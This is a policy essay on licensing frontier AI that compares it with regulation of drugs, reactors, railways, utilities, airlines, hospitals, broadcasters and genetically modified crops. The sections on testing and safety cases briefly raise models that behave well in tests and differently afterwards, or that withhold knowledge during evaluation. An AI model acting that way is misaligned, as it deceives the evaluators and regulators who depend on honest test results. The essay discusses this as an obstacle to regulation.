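Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong. Doctors can define liver damage, for example, measure it and estimate how often a drug causes it. For reactors, the usual measure is radiation dose. Experts still dispute the effects of very small doses. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop its rule that doses be "as low as reasonably achievable" but keep its dose limits. Even with the science in dispute, a dose limit gives the applicant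 and the regulator a shared number to use when they argue about safety.

AI has no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk, and Carpenter and Ezell think this may be the most important obstacle. They draw on the economist Frank Knight, who described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. The situation with AI may be worse, since there may be harms that nobody has thought to list.

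This objection is stronger against the comparison with medicines than the one with reactors. Engineers estimate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves and from the physics of the core, rather than from anything like a clinical trial. A law on AI could also name a few severe harms, such as help with making a biological weapon, without claiming to cover them all. But AI developers have no theory that lets them predict from a model's weights how it will behave, as engineers can predict how hot sodium will behave, so they depend much more on tests.

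The main tests are red-teaming exercises, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. Carpenter and Ezell compare them to the stress tests that financial institutions underwent before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. A model may also have seen the test questions during training. More worryingly, an advanced model, unlike a drug, might learn during training to behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

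Nearly all tests for catastrophic misuse are also surrogates. Nobody can ethically let a novice build a weapon with a model's help, so testers measure something that should precede it, such as the quality of the model's answers about laboratory work. Cancer researchers can check whether tumour shrinkage was associated with longer survival, but nobody has a comparable record of outcomes for an AI catastrophe that has never happened.

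An earlier safety evaluation may rule out little, as a problem with Anthropic's model Fable 5 showed in June 2026. Another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted US officials who had taken no part in its previous safety evaluations. The government responded with an export-control directive that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. Sexton complains that no systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 riskier than other models, and that the government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe.

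A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but a failed attack proves much less, because other testers might succeed with more time, better tools or fuller access to the model. Test results can therefore give an authority good grounds for refusing a licence but weaker grounds for granting one, which matters a great deal if the developer bears the burden of proof. Because it is also unclear how much a single bypass should count, a statute would have to specify how difficult a bypass must be and what harm it must make possible before the authority refuses a licence. Otherwise, officials could treat similar models differently.

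An AI model can also change when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, which makes evidence harder to combine. The FDA can pool data from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but an accident involving one modified model might be little guide to the risks of another. The law can partly address this if a developer keeps a model on its own servers and holds a version fixed, because the licence could cover only that version with its stated safeguards. Once the weights are published, the developer can't prevent others from modifying the model.

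An authority also needs to know what companies are building and that they are testing it. Drug companies would struggle to sell a secret medicine, because insurers pay only for recognised treatments. An AI company might develop a model without announcing it, although large training runs use so much computing power that the data centre's owner may notice. Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the weakness of the tests the greatest obstacles to approval regulation.

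Staffing is another obstacle, though more money could reduce it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates models, has a budget of $15 million, according to Sexton. The NRC's staff time for one average design certification would cost nearly four times as much. Sexton wants Congress to give the center at least $100 million a year.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the US government inspect and remove drugs only after they went on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Reporting rules for AI might similarly help regulators learn what to measure. But Carpenter and Ezell concede that this gradual approach has a serious problem, because the worst accidents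 might leave a society unable to recover and apply the lesson.

### The safety case as a reply

One reply is that AI regulators could ask each developer for a safety case instead of an equivalent of the standard drug trial. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) favour requiring developers to make a safety case for releasing a model before they begin to develop it.

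Suppose a developer claims that its model will not significantly help a novice to grow a dangerous virus. It could argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, and show that biologists tried hard to get useful instructions from it and failed. Or it could admit that the model has the knowledge, but argue that filters block dangerous answers and that staff will quickly notice anyone who gets past them. A reviewer can challenge the assumptions behind each argument. The second also depends on the developer's security, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters. The first would still hold after a theft, but it would fail if the model had the knowledge and withheld it during testing, or if further training could supply what was missing.

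TerraPower similarly identified the accidents its reactor had to withstand and argued that the reactor could withstand them. This approach suits new technology because the regulator does not have to write every test in advance. It also gives the work to the developer, which knows the system best.

But a safety case cannot supply missing evidence. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, every argument that relies on its observed behaviour becomes doubtful. The developer also chooses which dangers to discuss, and may leave out one that nobody has imagined. Without outside review, a safety case might be little more than a well-organised statement of the developer's opinion, so the authority needs reviewers who can repeat the important tests, inspect the developer's records and find the gaps in the argument.

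Before training, a safety case can cover only the developer's plans, such as how it would secure the data centre, what tests it would run during training and what results would make it stop. Mark and Scher borrow the idea of built-in protection against accidents from reactor licensing, such as isolating a system from outside networks and preventing anyone from copying it out. An authority could approve these plans in the limited way the NRC approved Kemmerer's construction, then require a fuller case for the finished model.

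A staged release might supply some of the evidence that drug trials do. Sexton proposes that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get access to a model before the public. The authority could then observe real use while there were still few users. This would work reasonably well for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but less well if one misuse could cause a disaster. The volunteers in a drug trial bear most of its risks and have agreed to them, whereas most victims of a cyberattack would never have used the model.

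A legislature could still write a safety finding for AI, but it would have to be narrow. For example, the authority might have to find that independent testers, after a specified amount of effort, had failed to get help with any of a list of severe harms from one version of a model, running on the developer's servers with stated safeguards. The licence could last six months and lapse earlier if the developer made a material change. Sexton also wants decisions to be time-limited and, where possible, reversible. Current tests could support a finding of this kind, but not a finding that a model poses no risk of catastrophe. If a statute required the second finding, an honest authority would have to refuse every application, and an authority under commercial pressure might sign findings it could not justify.

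## Writing a need finding: railways, airlines, power plants and hospitals

Some authorities must also decide whether the public needs a new service, however safe it is. US states began to require this of railways in the late nineteenth century. The test later spread to power plants, airlines and hospitals. By far the most evidence on whether the test works comes from the hospital laws.

### Two railways where one would do

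At common law, a company could become a public utility just by offering its service to the public. Hall's *Certificates of Convenience and Necessity* (1929) traces the certificate back to New York, which required one for railways in 1892 and for street railways in 1895.

The certificate was meant for industries with large fixed costs. Suppose a railway costs $10 million a year to own and maintain, however little it carries, and moves a million tonnes of freight. It must earn $10 a tonne to cover that cost. If a second company builds a parallel line and takes half the traffic, each must earn $20 a tonne. A regulator who sets rates high enough to cover both companies' costs makes shippers pay for a railway they don't need. If the regulator leaves prices alone, the companies may undercut each other until one goes bankrupt. Fleming (2020), in *Anti-Competition Regulation*, explains that legislators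 wanted to curb this "destructive competition", so they kept a new firm out unless it could convince regulators that it would meet an unmet demand.

These laws favoured existing providers. The Washington State Legislature amended its 1911 utility law to require a certificate for any new utility whose service was "similar in character and location" to an existing one. In a 1926 case that Fleming cites, an Illinois court set aside a certificate for a new bus line because two railways already served the route and should have had "the first right to furnish" the service, so passengers who preferred a bus had to wait for a railway to provide one.

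Congress adopted certificates for interstate railways in 1920, for trucks and buses in 1935, and for airlines and natural gas in 1938. States also applied similar tests to banks and small lenders, even though competitors in those businesses would not duplicate infrastructure such as railway track. In 1932, the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a certificate to sell ice. The court held that the restriction tended "to shut out new enterprises" and create monopolies, in a passage that the Capital Research Center quotes. Congress created several new kinds of certificate within six years of the ruling, although the center claims that it outlawed certificates of necessity altogether.

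### A power plant and its captive customers

States began to regulate electric utilities in earnest in about 1907, and nearly all did by about 1920, according to Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation*. Many states still give one company a monopoly over an area. Glosser explains that the state commission sets that company's retail rates, approves its major investments and lets it recover the approved costs from customers. Those customers can't switch to another supplier if the company builds an unneeded plant.

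Suppose such a utility applies for a certificate to build a 500-megawatt gas plant. It must first show a shortage. It forecasts that peak demand will be 5,000 megawatts in eight years and adds a reserve margin, the spare capacity that utilities keep in case plants fail or demand is higher than expected. With a margin of 15 per cent, it needs 5,750 megawatts of capacity, and it expects to have 5,400. The shortage is therefore 350 megawatts, and the utility must explain why it wants to build 500.

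The commission then considers alternatives, such as building a smaller plant, buying power from another company under contract, or delaying the retirement of an old plant. The utility's long-term resource plan, which the commission reviews separately, should already have compared such options. The commission also asks what each option would cost and which customers would pay.

Intervenors can challenge all of this. A steelworks might hire an economist to argue that the forecast is too high, and an advocate for households might argue that one large customer accounts for most of the growth and should pay for it. In its final order, the commission might approve 250 megawatts now and the rest only once the new customers have signed contracts.

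A certificate does not settle who pays if the forecast proves wrong. Commissions judge whether an investment was prudent, meaning reasonable given what the utility knew when it made it. A prudent plant can still become a stranded investment, with too few customers left to pay for it, and the remaining customers have traditionally borne the cost. Glosser describes an Idaho law that shifts this risk to new customers that need more than 50 megawatts, as many data centres do. They must pay their full share of the plants and lines built for them, and provide financial security in case they leave or use less power than they promised.

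Idaho's approach suggests that a need test matters most when households will bear the loss if the forecast is wrong, because someone must then check it on their behalf. If the people who ask for a plant will bear the loss, they already have good reason to check the forecast themselves.

### Forty years of airline routes

The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) controlled entry to US airline routes from 1938 to 1978. It also regulated fares, awarded subsidies and controlled mergers. The airlines already flying the main routes when it began effectively kept them. According to Yesterday's Airlines' *The Regulated Era 1938-1978*, the law did not formally bar newcomers, but an applicant for a route had to show a proven ability to serve it, which no new airline could do.

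Established airlines also had to apply to add a route. The World Airline Historical Society's *40 Years of Airline Deregulation* describes how these applications became cases that lasted months or years, with appeals by airlines that hoped to keep rivals off their profitable routes. The CAB also awarded routes to keep particular airlines healthy, which had little to do with whether passengers needed another flight. At the end of the Second World War there were 15 main domestic airlines, and the CAB gave longer routes to those that flew only short routes within a small area, because it feared they would otherwise struggle.

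Airlines were also a weaker case for a need test than railways, because an airline that overestimates demand between two cities can fly its aircraft somewhere else, while a railway can't move an embankment. An airline's mistaken entry into a market therefore wastes less and is easier to reverse.

Congress ended the system with the *Airline Deregulation Act* of 1978. Comparing fares before and after the Act is an imperfect way to measure what the CAB's control of entry cost, because the Act freed fares as well as routes, and fuel prices and aircraft were changing too. Hospitals offer a better comparison, because some states dropped their need tests while others kept them.

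### Certificates of need for hospitals

A certificate-of-need law requires a hospital or clinic to prove that a community needs a new building, service or machine. New York passed the first in 1964. Insurers and the government then generally paid hospitals whatever treatment had cost, so a hospital had little reason not to buy a scanner that its neighbour already had. Hospitals competed for prestige through equipment and amenities, and then had reason to fill the extra beds. Economists called this the medical arms race. The need test was meant to stop it, much as a need test for railways had stopped companies from building a second line.

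Congress spread certificate-of-need laws to more states through the *National Health Planning and Resources Development Act* of 1974, which threatened to withhold federal health funds from states without one. Conover and Bailey (2020), in *Certificate of need laws*, note that Congress kept postponing the penalties and never applied them. The threat still worked, and within about four years only three states lacked a programme. Congress repealed the Act in 1986. By then Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, had begun paying a fixed sum for each diagnosis, which made it harder for hospitals to pass on the cost of idle beds.

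The number of states that still have these laws depends on what one counts. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *Repeal or retool states assess certificate of need laws* lists 35 and Washington, DC. *Certificate of Need* (Slivinski and Mitchell, 2026) counts 39 states, including three that require certificates only for ambulance services. The Cicero Institute's *Certificate of Need Playbook* (2025) counts 41 and Washington, DC. Many of the laws are narrow. By Slivinski and Mitchell's count, 34 states require a certificate for nursing-home beds but only 20 for an MRI scanner.

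The number is likely to fall. The Trump administration has tied part of a $50 billion rural health fund to whether states loosen their certificate-of-need laws. HFMA's *States overhaul certificate-of-need laws* (2026) reports that Tennessee's legislature voted in April 2026 to end certificates for most acute-care hospitals in 2030. CBS News' *Trump dangles rural health dollars to push states to change hospital laws* reports that, starting in January, South Carolina will no longer require certificates for new hospitals.

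Officials usually project a community's need for health facilities from its population and from how heavily patients use existing ones. The state health plans that set out this need can go out of date. LawAtlas' *Certificate of Need Laws* (2022) found that 22 jurisdictions required a state health plan but only 16 had a current one. A plan can also prevent a provider from applying. Jay Singleton, an eye surgeon in New Bern, North Carolina, wanted to operate at his own clinic for much less than the local hospital charged. He could not apply because the state's plan showed no need for more operating capacity in his county. Carolina Public Press' *Fixing NC's troubled hospital approval system* (2026) reports that he sued in 2020, a panel of judges upheld the state's certificate-of-need law in December 2025, and he has appealed.

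### What happened to cost, access and quality

Many researchers have simply compared states that have these laws with states that don't. This is weak evidence, because the states also differ in other ways. For example, Slivinski and Mitchell find 21.5 hospitals per 100,000 rural residents in poorer states without hospital certificates, compared with 7.4 in similar states with them. But the states without certificates include Montana, Wyoming and South Dakota, where people live far apart and each hospital serves few people. An earlier study by Ascendient found no detectable difference in the number of hospitals once it allowed for land area.

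A better method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time in states that repeal their laws with changes in similar states that keep them. If the number of surgery centres rises by 50 per cent in a state that repeals its law and by 10 per cent in the others, the researcher attributes the extra 40 percentage points to the repeal. This works best when several states repeal their laws, since one state might have had an unusual decade. Other researchers compare places on either side of a state border, though other state policies change at the border too.

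*What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) sorts the research by method. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, but many of its conclusions are unfavourable to the laws. The table gives the review's counts, with difference-in-differences and border studies in the last column.

| Effect of the laws on | All studies | Studies with stronger methods |
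|---|---|---|
| Number of competing facilities | 16 found fewer, 4 no clear effect | 7 found fewer, 3 no clear effect |
| Surgeries per hospital | 14 found more | 5 found more |
| Total surgeries | 3 found more, 5 fewer, 5 no clear effect | 1 found fewer, 2 no clear effect |
| Prices | 8 studies with split results | None |
| Hospital efficiency | 10 found lower, 1 higher, 6 no clear effect | 3 found lower |
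| Quality of care given only in hospitals | Nearly all found worse, mixed or unclear results | 5 of 6 found worse |
| Quality of care also given elsewhere | 5 of 7 found better | The only one found better |

The laws generally keep competitors out. Stratmann and colleagues, whose 2024 study Courtemanche and Garuccio consider particularly rigorous, examined six states that stopped requiring certificates for outpatient surgery centres between 1991 and 2019. After repeal, centres per resident rose by more than 40 per cent on average, and by more than 90 per cent in rural areas. The effect varies, however. In Florida, the number of surgery centres grew only as fast as the population after repeal, although the number of home health agencies doubled within a decade, according to Cavanaugh (2026) in *CON Quarterly*, a newsletter that campaigns against the laws.

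The laws also restrict existing hospitals. Joskow estimated in 1980 that the laws reduced the supply of beds by about 6 per cent and made hospitals more likely to turn patients away, according to the Institute for Justice's *Appendix of Certificate of Need (CON) Studies*. Having fewer beds might have been an improvement when hospitals had an incentive to fill unnecessary ones, but the reduction is harder to defend now that Medicare pays hospitals by diagnosis.

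One border study does support the original theory. Horwitz and colleagues found in 2024 that certificate laws made patients less likely to receive scans of low medical value and had a negligible effect on valuable ones. One would expect this if some scanners create their own demand.

The evidence on total spending is less clear. Conover and Sloan found in 2003 that hospital spending per resident rose after several states repealed their laws, whereas Bailey and Hamami found in 2023 that repeal in four states reduced health spending per person by about 3 per cent. In a newer analysis covering 1980 to 2020, Bailey and Shakya estimate that repeal lowered health spending relative to the size of a state's economy by 7.6 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Study Links Certificate-of-Need Repeals to Lower Health Spending* (2026). A legislature therefore has little reason to expect a need test to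 save money.

Supporters argue plausibly that certificate laws could make patients safer by concentrating all heart operations in a few hospitals, since surgeons tend to get better with practice. Conover and Bailey reviewed 90 articles and found that the laws reduced deaths from heart surgery on average but increased deaths among older people overall. Some of the stronger studies contradict even the result on heart surgery. After Pennsylvania repealed its law in 1996, for instance, Cutler and colleagues found that bypass patients moved towards surgeons with lower death rates. In a border study, Chiu found that the laws raised deaths from heart attacks by 6 to 10 per cent three years after they took effect.

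The results for outpatient care are more favourable, perhaps because officials use the application to check a clinic's safety. They might ask, for example, how a surgery centre would get a patient to hospital in an emergency. But this benefit would come from a safety finding, which a state could require for every clinic without also asking whether the county had enough clinics.

Hospitals now defend the laws mainly as a way to protect care for the poor, which is the best current argument for them but remains largely untested. A surgery centre can choose well-insured patients who need profitable operations, while a hospital must treat anyone who arrives in an emergency. If the hospital loses the income from those operations, it may close its maternity ward. Ascendient reported that Ohio lost 14 hospitals with maternity programmes after repealing its law. Stratmann and colleagues found no evidence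 that repeal caused rural hospitals to close, but their estimate was so imprecise that closures could have more than doubled without the study detecting it.

Reviewers disagree about how strongly to condemn the laws. Mitchell (2025) reviews 128 studies in *Certificate-of-Need laws in healthcare* and calls the evidence that the laws fail "overwhelming". In an updated count, he and Slivinski classify 53 per cent of 448 statistical tests as unfavourable to the laws and 12 per cent as favourable. Courtemanche and Garuccio object that one well-designed study can be worth more than many weak ones. Conover and Bailey estimate that the laws' costs exceed their benefits by 8 per cent, or about $302 million a year, but call this quite uncertain. The stronger studies in the table still point mostly against the laws, and an authority that wants to keep competitors out should have better evidence than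 these studies provide.

### A rival's right to object

Need depends partly on what existing suppliers already provide, so it seems natural to let them give evidence. A hospital knows how many of its beds are empty and can point out that an applicant has counted the same patients twice. But it also benefits if the application is refused. Courtemanche and Garuccio found that only six of 38 states prevent outsiders from intervening in an application. Critics call the result a "competitor's veto".

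A rival can use the process to delay an applicant. In Connecticut, any three people can force a public hearing by written request, which moves the authority's deadline for a decision from 90 days after its review begins to 60 days after the hearing record closes. In the meantime, the applicant must keep its money and staff ready and may also have to pay consultants. In North Carolina, consultants' fees for an appeal alone could reach $300,000, by one 2011 estimate.

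Objections also seem to affect the outcome. Between 2019 and 2023, Kentucky refused 57 per cent of applications that someone opposed in a full review and 16 per cent of those that nobody opposed. Decisions took an average of 10.2 months with opposition and 5.4 without. This doesn't prove that the objections caused the refusals, since rivals may choose to oppose the weakest applications or those most likely to take their patients. But it does show why a hospital might think an objection worth the expense.

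The refusal rate also understates the effect, because some applicants withdraw and others never apply. In one study, West Virginia refused only 4 per cent of applications, but applicants withdrew another 17 per cent because competitors opposed them. In Delaware, the health system ChristianaCare proposed two small hospitals, each with eight emergency and eight inpatient beds. Three competing systems objected, and the state board rejected both projects by 8 votes to 1, as WHYY's *Delaware hospital regulators deny ChristianaCare’s Kent and Sussex ‘microhospital’ applications* reports. The board may have been right about the need, but another company considering Delaware would notice that competitors had opposed the projects.

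Carolina Public Press' *Needed hospital beds across NC delayed by industry appeals* (2026) reports that legal challenges keep delaying hospital beds even after North Carolina has awarded the certificates. CBS News reports that one hospital there spent three years in court before it broke ground in 2026. The state had already found that people needed these facilities, so the appeals defeated the purpose of the need test.

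Competitors may also bargain with an applicant. Slivinski and Mitchell explain that some withdraw their objections once the newcomer agrees to stay out of their territory, an agreement that would ordinarily violate antitrust law. The Cato Institute's *CON Job* describes the same pattern among furniture movers in Missouri, where the law required proof of "public need" but did not define it. A mover named Munie faced a wait of six months to a year, so he asked instead for permission to work in only part of St. Louis. His competitors did not object, and customers elsewhere in the state who might have wanted a cheaper mover took no part in the bargain.

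A hospital can also protect itself from competition more subtly, by exploiting the formula for need. If officials refuse new beds whenever existing hospitals are less than, say, 75 per cent full, it can stay at 70 per cent. An authority could reduce this problem by using data that no single company controls, and by letting rivals submit evidence without giving them the right to force a hearing or appeal. Rhode Island's governor has proposed limits on the delays that competitors can cause after the state issues a certificate.

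Established hospitals may not gain much from these laws. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that most studies find the laws reduce hospital profits, perhaps because the same laws that keep out a hospital's rivals also require it to get permission to expand. The public could therefore lose the benefits of competition without anyone else gaining much.

### Whether frontier AI needs a need test

The power plant remains the best case for a need finding because one network can serve an area more cheaply than two, customers who can't leave may have to pay for a mistake, and the commission can compare a forecast with years of electricity use. The case is much weaker if investors bear the loss, a company can easily repurpose the equipment, or officials can't reliably measure demand. Protecting an unprofitable public service might also justify a need finding, but usually only if the state can't protect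 that service directly. Tennessee, for example, plans to replace its hospital certificates with a licence that requires hospitals to treat poorer patients, which addresses the problem without limiting the number of hospitals.

Like a railway, a frontier AI model costs a great deal to build and comparatively little to provide to one more customer, so several companies may spend billions on models that do nearly the same thing. But their investors pay for this duplication, and no regulator sets the price of a chatbot to guarantee that they get their money back. Customers can usually switch to another model. Electricity is a partial exception, because households may end up paying for a power plant that an AI company asked for and then did not use. The utility commission can deal with that when it considers the plant, without deciding whether the public needs the model.

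Officials would also struggle to measure the need for a new model. They can count empty hospital beds, but people often discover what a general-purpose model is useful for only after they have it. An authority might instead ask whether existing models could already do the tasks in the application. Established developers would then have an incentive to say that theirs could. A newcomer with a safer model might lose to companies whose models were already on sale, and the need test would not make those older models safer.

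A stronger argument for a need test is that if every additional frontier model slightly increases the chance of a catastrophe, society might reasonably refuse to accept that risk for a service it already has. This is a good reason to ask what a new model would add. But the number of models is a poor measure of risk, since one badly secured model could be more dangerous than five well-secured ones. An authority could instead compare the new model's likely benefits with its risks, as the FDA does for a medicine, and give little weight to benefits that existing models already provide. It could do this within a public-interest finding, without requiring proof of unmet demand or giving competitors a right to object. On present evidence, a licence to deploy a frontier model should not depend on a separate need finding.

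## Limiting the authority's discretion: broadcasting, gene technology and US speech law

A public-interest finding lets an authority weigh almost anything, so a legislature that requires one must decide how much discretion to leave officials. The United States has applied a very open-ended test to broadcasters since 1927, while Norway has applied a more detailed one to genetically modified organisms since 1993. Licensing AI models in the United States would also raise a problem that licensing reactors and medicines does not, because courts may treat some of what a model produces as speech.

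### A phrase Congress did not define

In the mid-1920s the US government had no power to refuse anyone a radio licence, and stations interfered with each other's signals. The Radio Act of 1927 created a commission to choose among applicants according to the public "convenience, interest, or necessity". Congress borrowed these words from the law on railways and utilities, where a regulator could ask whether a town needed a second line. It did not explain what they meant for a station that might broadcast anything from sermons to advertisements. The Act also forbade the commission to censor programmes, although it could hardly judge a station's service to the public without considering what the station broadcast.

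In 1930 the commission refused to renew the licence of KFKB, a Kansas station on which John Brinkley prescribed his own remedies to listeners he had never examined. An appeals court upheld the refusal the next year, reasoning that it was not censorship because the commission had judged the station's past conduct and had not inspected any programme in advance. The public was probably better off without Brinkley's prescriptions, but the ruling also meant a broadcaster could lose its licence over what it had already aired.

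Congress replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934 and kept the test. The Supreme Court considered it in 1943, in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States*. The FCC had adopted rules against licensing stations whose contracts gave a network too much control over them, for example by stopping a station from carrying any other network's programmes. The networks argued that the test was too vague to be a standard and that the rules violated free speech.

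Justice Felix Frankfurter's majority opinion rejected both arguments. He thought the test was as concrete as such a complicated subject allowed. He also reasoned that the government had to turn some applicants away because more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies. Refusing them a licence for that reason did not in itself deny them free speech. But he said the case would be wholly different if the FCC chose among applicants by their political, economic or social views.

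A broadcaster must pass the test again when its licence expires, which for television now happens every eight years. The FCC's *Defendants’ Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing by government lawyers, explains that the FCC grants a renewal if the station meets the statutory criteria. It must hold a hearing if the record raises substantial questions of fact about the public interest, or if it can't make the finding for some other reason, such as serious or repeated violations of the law. Buying a station also requires the FCC's consent, so a media merger can depend on the same test.

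The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" standard for broadcast licences had no definite meaning, and that the FCC's inconsistent decisions had kept it from acquiring one. He also rejected the argument that officials had to allocate frequencies because they were scarce. Land and labour are scarce too, and their owners sell them to the highest bidder without an official deciding which buyer would best serve the public. The government could define rights to use a frequency, as it does for land, and let people buy and sell them. Coase compared the FCC to a hypothetical federal commission that chose who could publish a newspaper in each town, which Americans would never have accepted.

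Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, has nearly the opposite complaint. He argued in the Brookings commentary that broadcasters had managed to weaken their public duties, such as fairness and a diversity of voices. He blames the licences themselves, which kept competitors out and made the holders rich enough to gain political power. He expects a licence for the largest AI developers to enrich them in the same way.

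Coase feared the FCC's power over broadcasters, while Wheeler worried that the companies had power over their regulator. Both could be right, because a regulator will struggle to enforce a vague duty against a powerful company but can easily invoke it against an unpopular one.

Wheeler would prefer standards for the effects of all AI, with a new agency to enforce them. The FCC already regulates some products this way. Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered toy, had to meet limits on its radio signal, but the FCC did not tell the manufacturer how to design it. Wheeler also warns that freely available models would be like pirate radio. While he was chairman, the FCC shut down a pirate station run from a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Inspectors can trace a pirate station by its signal, but a model running on someone's own computer may give no sign that it is there. This is a good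 reason to have rules for unlicensed models as well, but it doesn't show that licensing the most dangerous models would be useless.

### The FCC and ABC

The FCC's power over mergers became controversial in July 2025, when it let the film company Skydance buy Paramount, which owns the CBS network. Earlier that month, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle President Trump's lawsuit over how CBS had edited an interview. Skydance promised the FCC that it would appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, welcomed this as a way to restore trust in the news. Anna Gomez, its only Democratic commissioner, voted against the deal and accused the FCC of interfering with editorial decisions. Because the promise was formally Skydance's own, the FCC could influence news coverage without ordering anyone to change it.

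The next dispute was about ABC, which Disney owns. In September 2025 Carr criticised a monologue by Jimmy Kimmel, the host of a late-night ABC show, and said of possible action against the company, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." ABC briefly suspended the show. In April 2026 Kimmel joked that the president's wife had the glow of an expectant widow, and Trump called for ABC to fire him. The next day the FCC ordered all eight television stations that ABC owns to apply early to renew their licences. CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses* reports that the licences were due for renewal between 2028 and 2031. ABC (2026) complained in its lawsuit that it had 30 days to prepare applications that normally take months.

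The FCC gives a different reason for the order. Its lawyers told the court that it had spent a year investigating whether Disney's company-wide diversity policies discriminated unlawfully, and that Disney's answers had been deficient. A longstanding FCC rule allows it to call for early renewal to help an investigation. The FCC insisted that it had not decided the outcome and that the stations had lost nothing, since they could keep broadcasting throughout. Winslow's *Carr Calls ABC Suit `Meritless'* reports that Carr also defended the wider power, arguing that broadcasters, unlike newspapers, podcasts or cable channels, had accepted public-interest duties in exchange for free use of the airwaves.

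ABC replied that the investigation was a pretext. TV Tech's *ABC Blasts FCC Early Station Renewal Demand as `Unconstitutional Retaliation’* reports that an ABC station told the FCC the company had handed over more than 11,000 pages on an agreed schedule and had heard no complaint. *ABC accuses Trump’s FCC of ‘unconstitutional retaliation’ in station license fight* (Stelter and Reilly, 2026) quotes ABC's statement that the FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than 50 years. On the day the applications were due, the FCC published a notice about broadcasters' public-interest duties, which it said included a ban on "news distortion". Gomez objected that the public interest "does not mean this administration's interests".

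The early review also gave ABC's political opponents a chance to object. The Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group, notes that a coalition of conservative groups asked the FCC to refuse the renewals because of the network's alleged bias. The FCC had opened the proceeding to examine employment practices, but an open-ended test let objectors raise the network's news coverage.

On 25 November 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan ordered the FCC to stop the early renewal proceedings while the lawsuit continues. She also refused to dismiss the suit (Lindsay 2026, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*). She found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation, and cited at least 11 occasions when Trump publicly urged the FCC to take away ABC's licences. Laughing Place's *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses*, which relays a report by Deadline, adds that she did not find the FCC's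 explanation credible. The ruling is preliminary, and the FCC told CBS News that the ruling was wrong on the facts and the law and that the agency expected to win.

The FCC had not refused any licence, but AliKhan found that the threat had already changed ABC's editorial decisions. For example, ABC put Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a political candidate, on YouTube instead of broadcasting it. A right to appeal against a refusal may therefore come too late to protect a company, which could give in long before it is refused a licence. The FCC also argued that the case was in the wrong court because Congress had reserved review of the FCC's orders for the courts of appeals, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*.

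AliKhan did not grant a broader order against threats and coercion, and the FCC may continue its other investigations. A court can stop one abusive proceeding, but the FCC keeps its discretion under the statute.

### Norway's longer list of questions

Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 also covers more than safety, but it gives officials more guidance on what to consider. The Act's purpose is to ensure that people produce and use genetically modified organisms in an ethically justifiable and socially acceptable way, in line with sustainable development and without harm to health or the environment. Releasing such an organism, for example by planting a crop, requires approval. The authority may grant it only if there is no risk of harm to health or the environment. It must then give considerable weight to whether the release would benefit society and promote sustainable development.

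A crop must therefore be safe whatever its benefits, but a safe crop could still be refused approval because it offered Norwegians nothing of value.

Norwegian regulations and guidance break these broad criteria into questions. To assess the benefit to society, officials may ask whether there is demand for the product, whether it would help solve a social problem, and whether an existing product would do the job as well. To assess sustainability, they may ask how it would affect other countries and later generations, including how its benefits would be divided between rich and poor. Ethics is a separate part of the assessment, so someone who objects to the treatment of animals, for example, does not have to present the objection as a claim about health.

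Suppose a company applies to sell maize that survives a particular weedkiller. Even if the company shows that the maize is safe to eat and that farmers want it, officials could still ask whether farmers would use more weedkiller, whether weeds would become resistant to it, and whether ordinary maize with better crop rotation would bring the same benefit. The company would know in advance that it had to answer these questions, whereas a US broadcaster might learn what the public interest required only when someone challenged its licence.

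Norway has approved very little under the Act. By the early 2020s it had allowed imports of some carnations with altered colours, sold as cut flowers, but nobody grew genetically modified crops there. This record doesn't show whether the criteria worked, because the few approvals could reflect either sound judgement about crops that offered Norway little or a test so demanding that it kept useful products out. Norwegian consumers and farmers also had little enthusiasm for such crops, and companies had little reason to prepare a difficult application for so small a market.

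A list of questions also doesn't determine how much weight officials should give each answer. Two officials could agree that the maize would raise farmers' incomes and increase the use of weedkiller and still disagree about whether to approve it. The Norwegian approach therefore limits which factors officials may consider more than it limits their decisions.

### When a model licence restrains speech

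The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress from abridging freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. A licence to release an AI model would be a prior restraint if releasing or using the model counts as speech. Mark and Scher examine this in detail and conclude that courts would probably allow a carefully written licence.

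Mark and Scher treat the parts of a model separately. Engineers write and discuss training algorithms, so these are probably speech. In the 1990s a federal court agreed with Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, that the government's licensing rules restrained his speech. The appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the machine instructions that people do not normally read. Mark and Scher think a model's weights are more like object code, since nobody communicates ideas by discussing billions of numbers one at a time.

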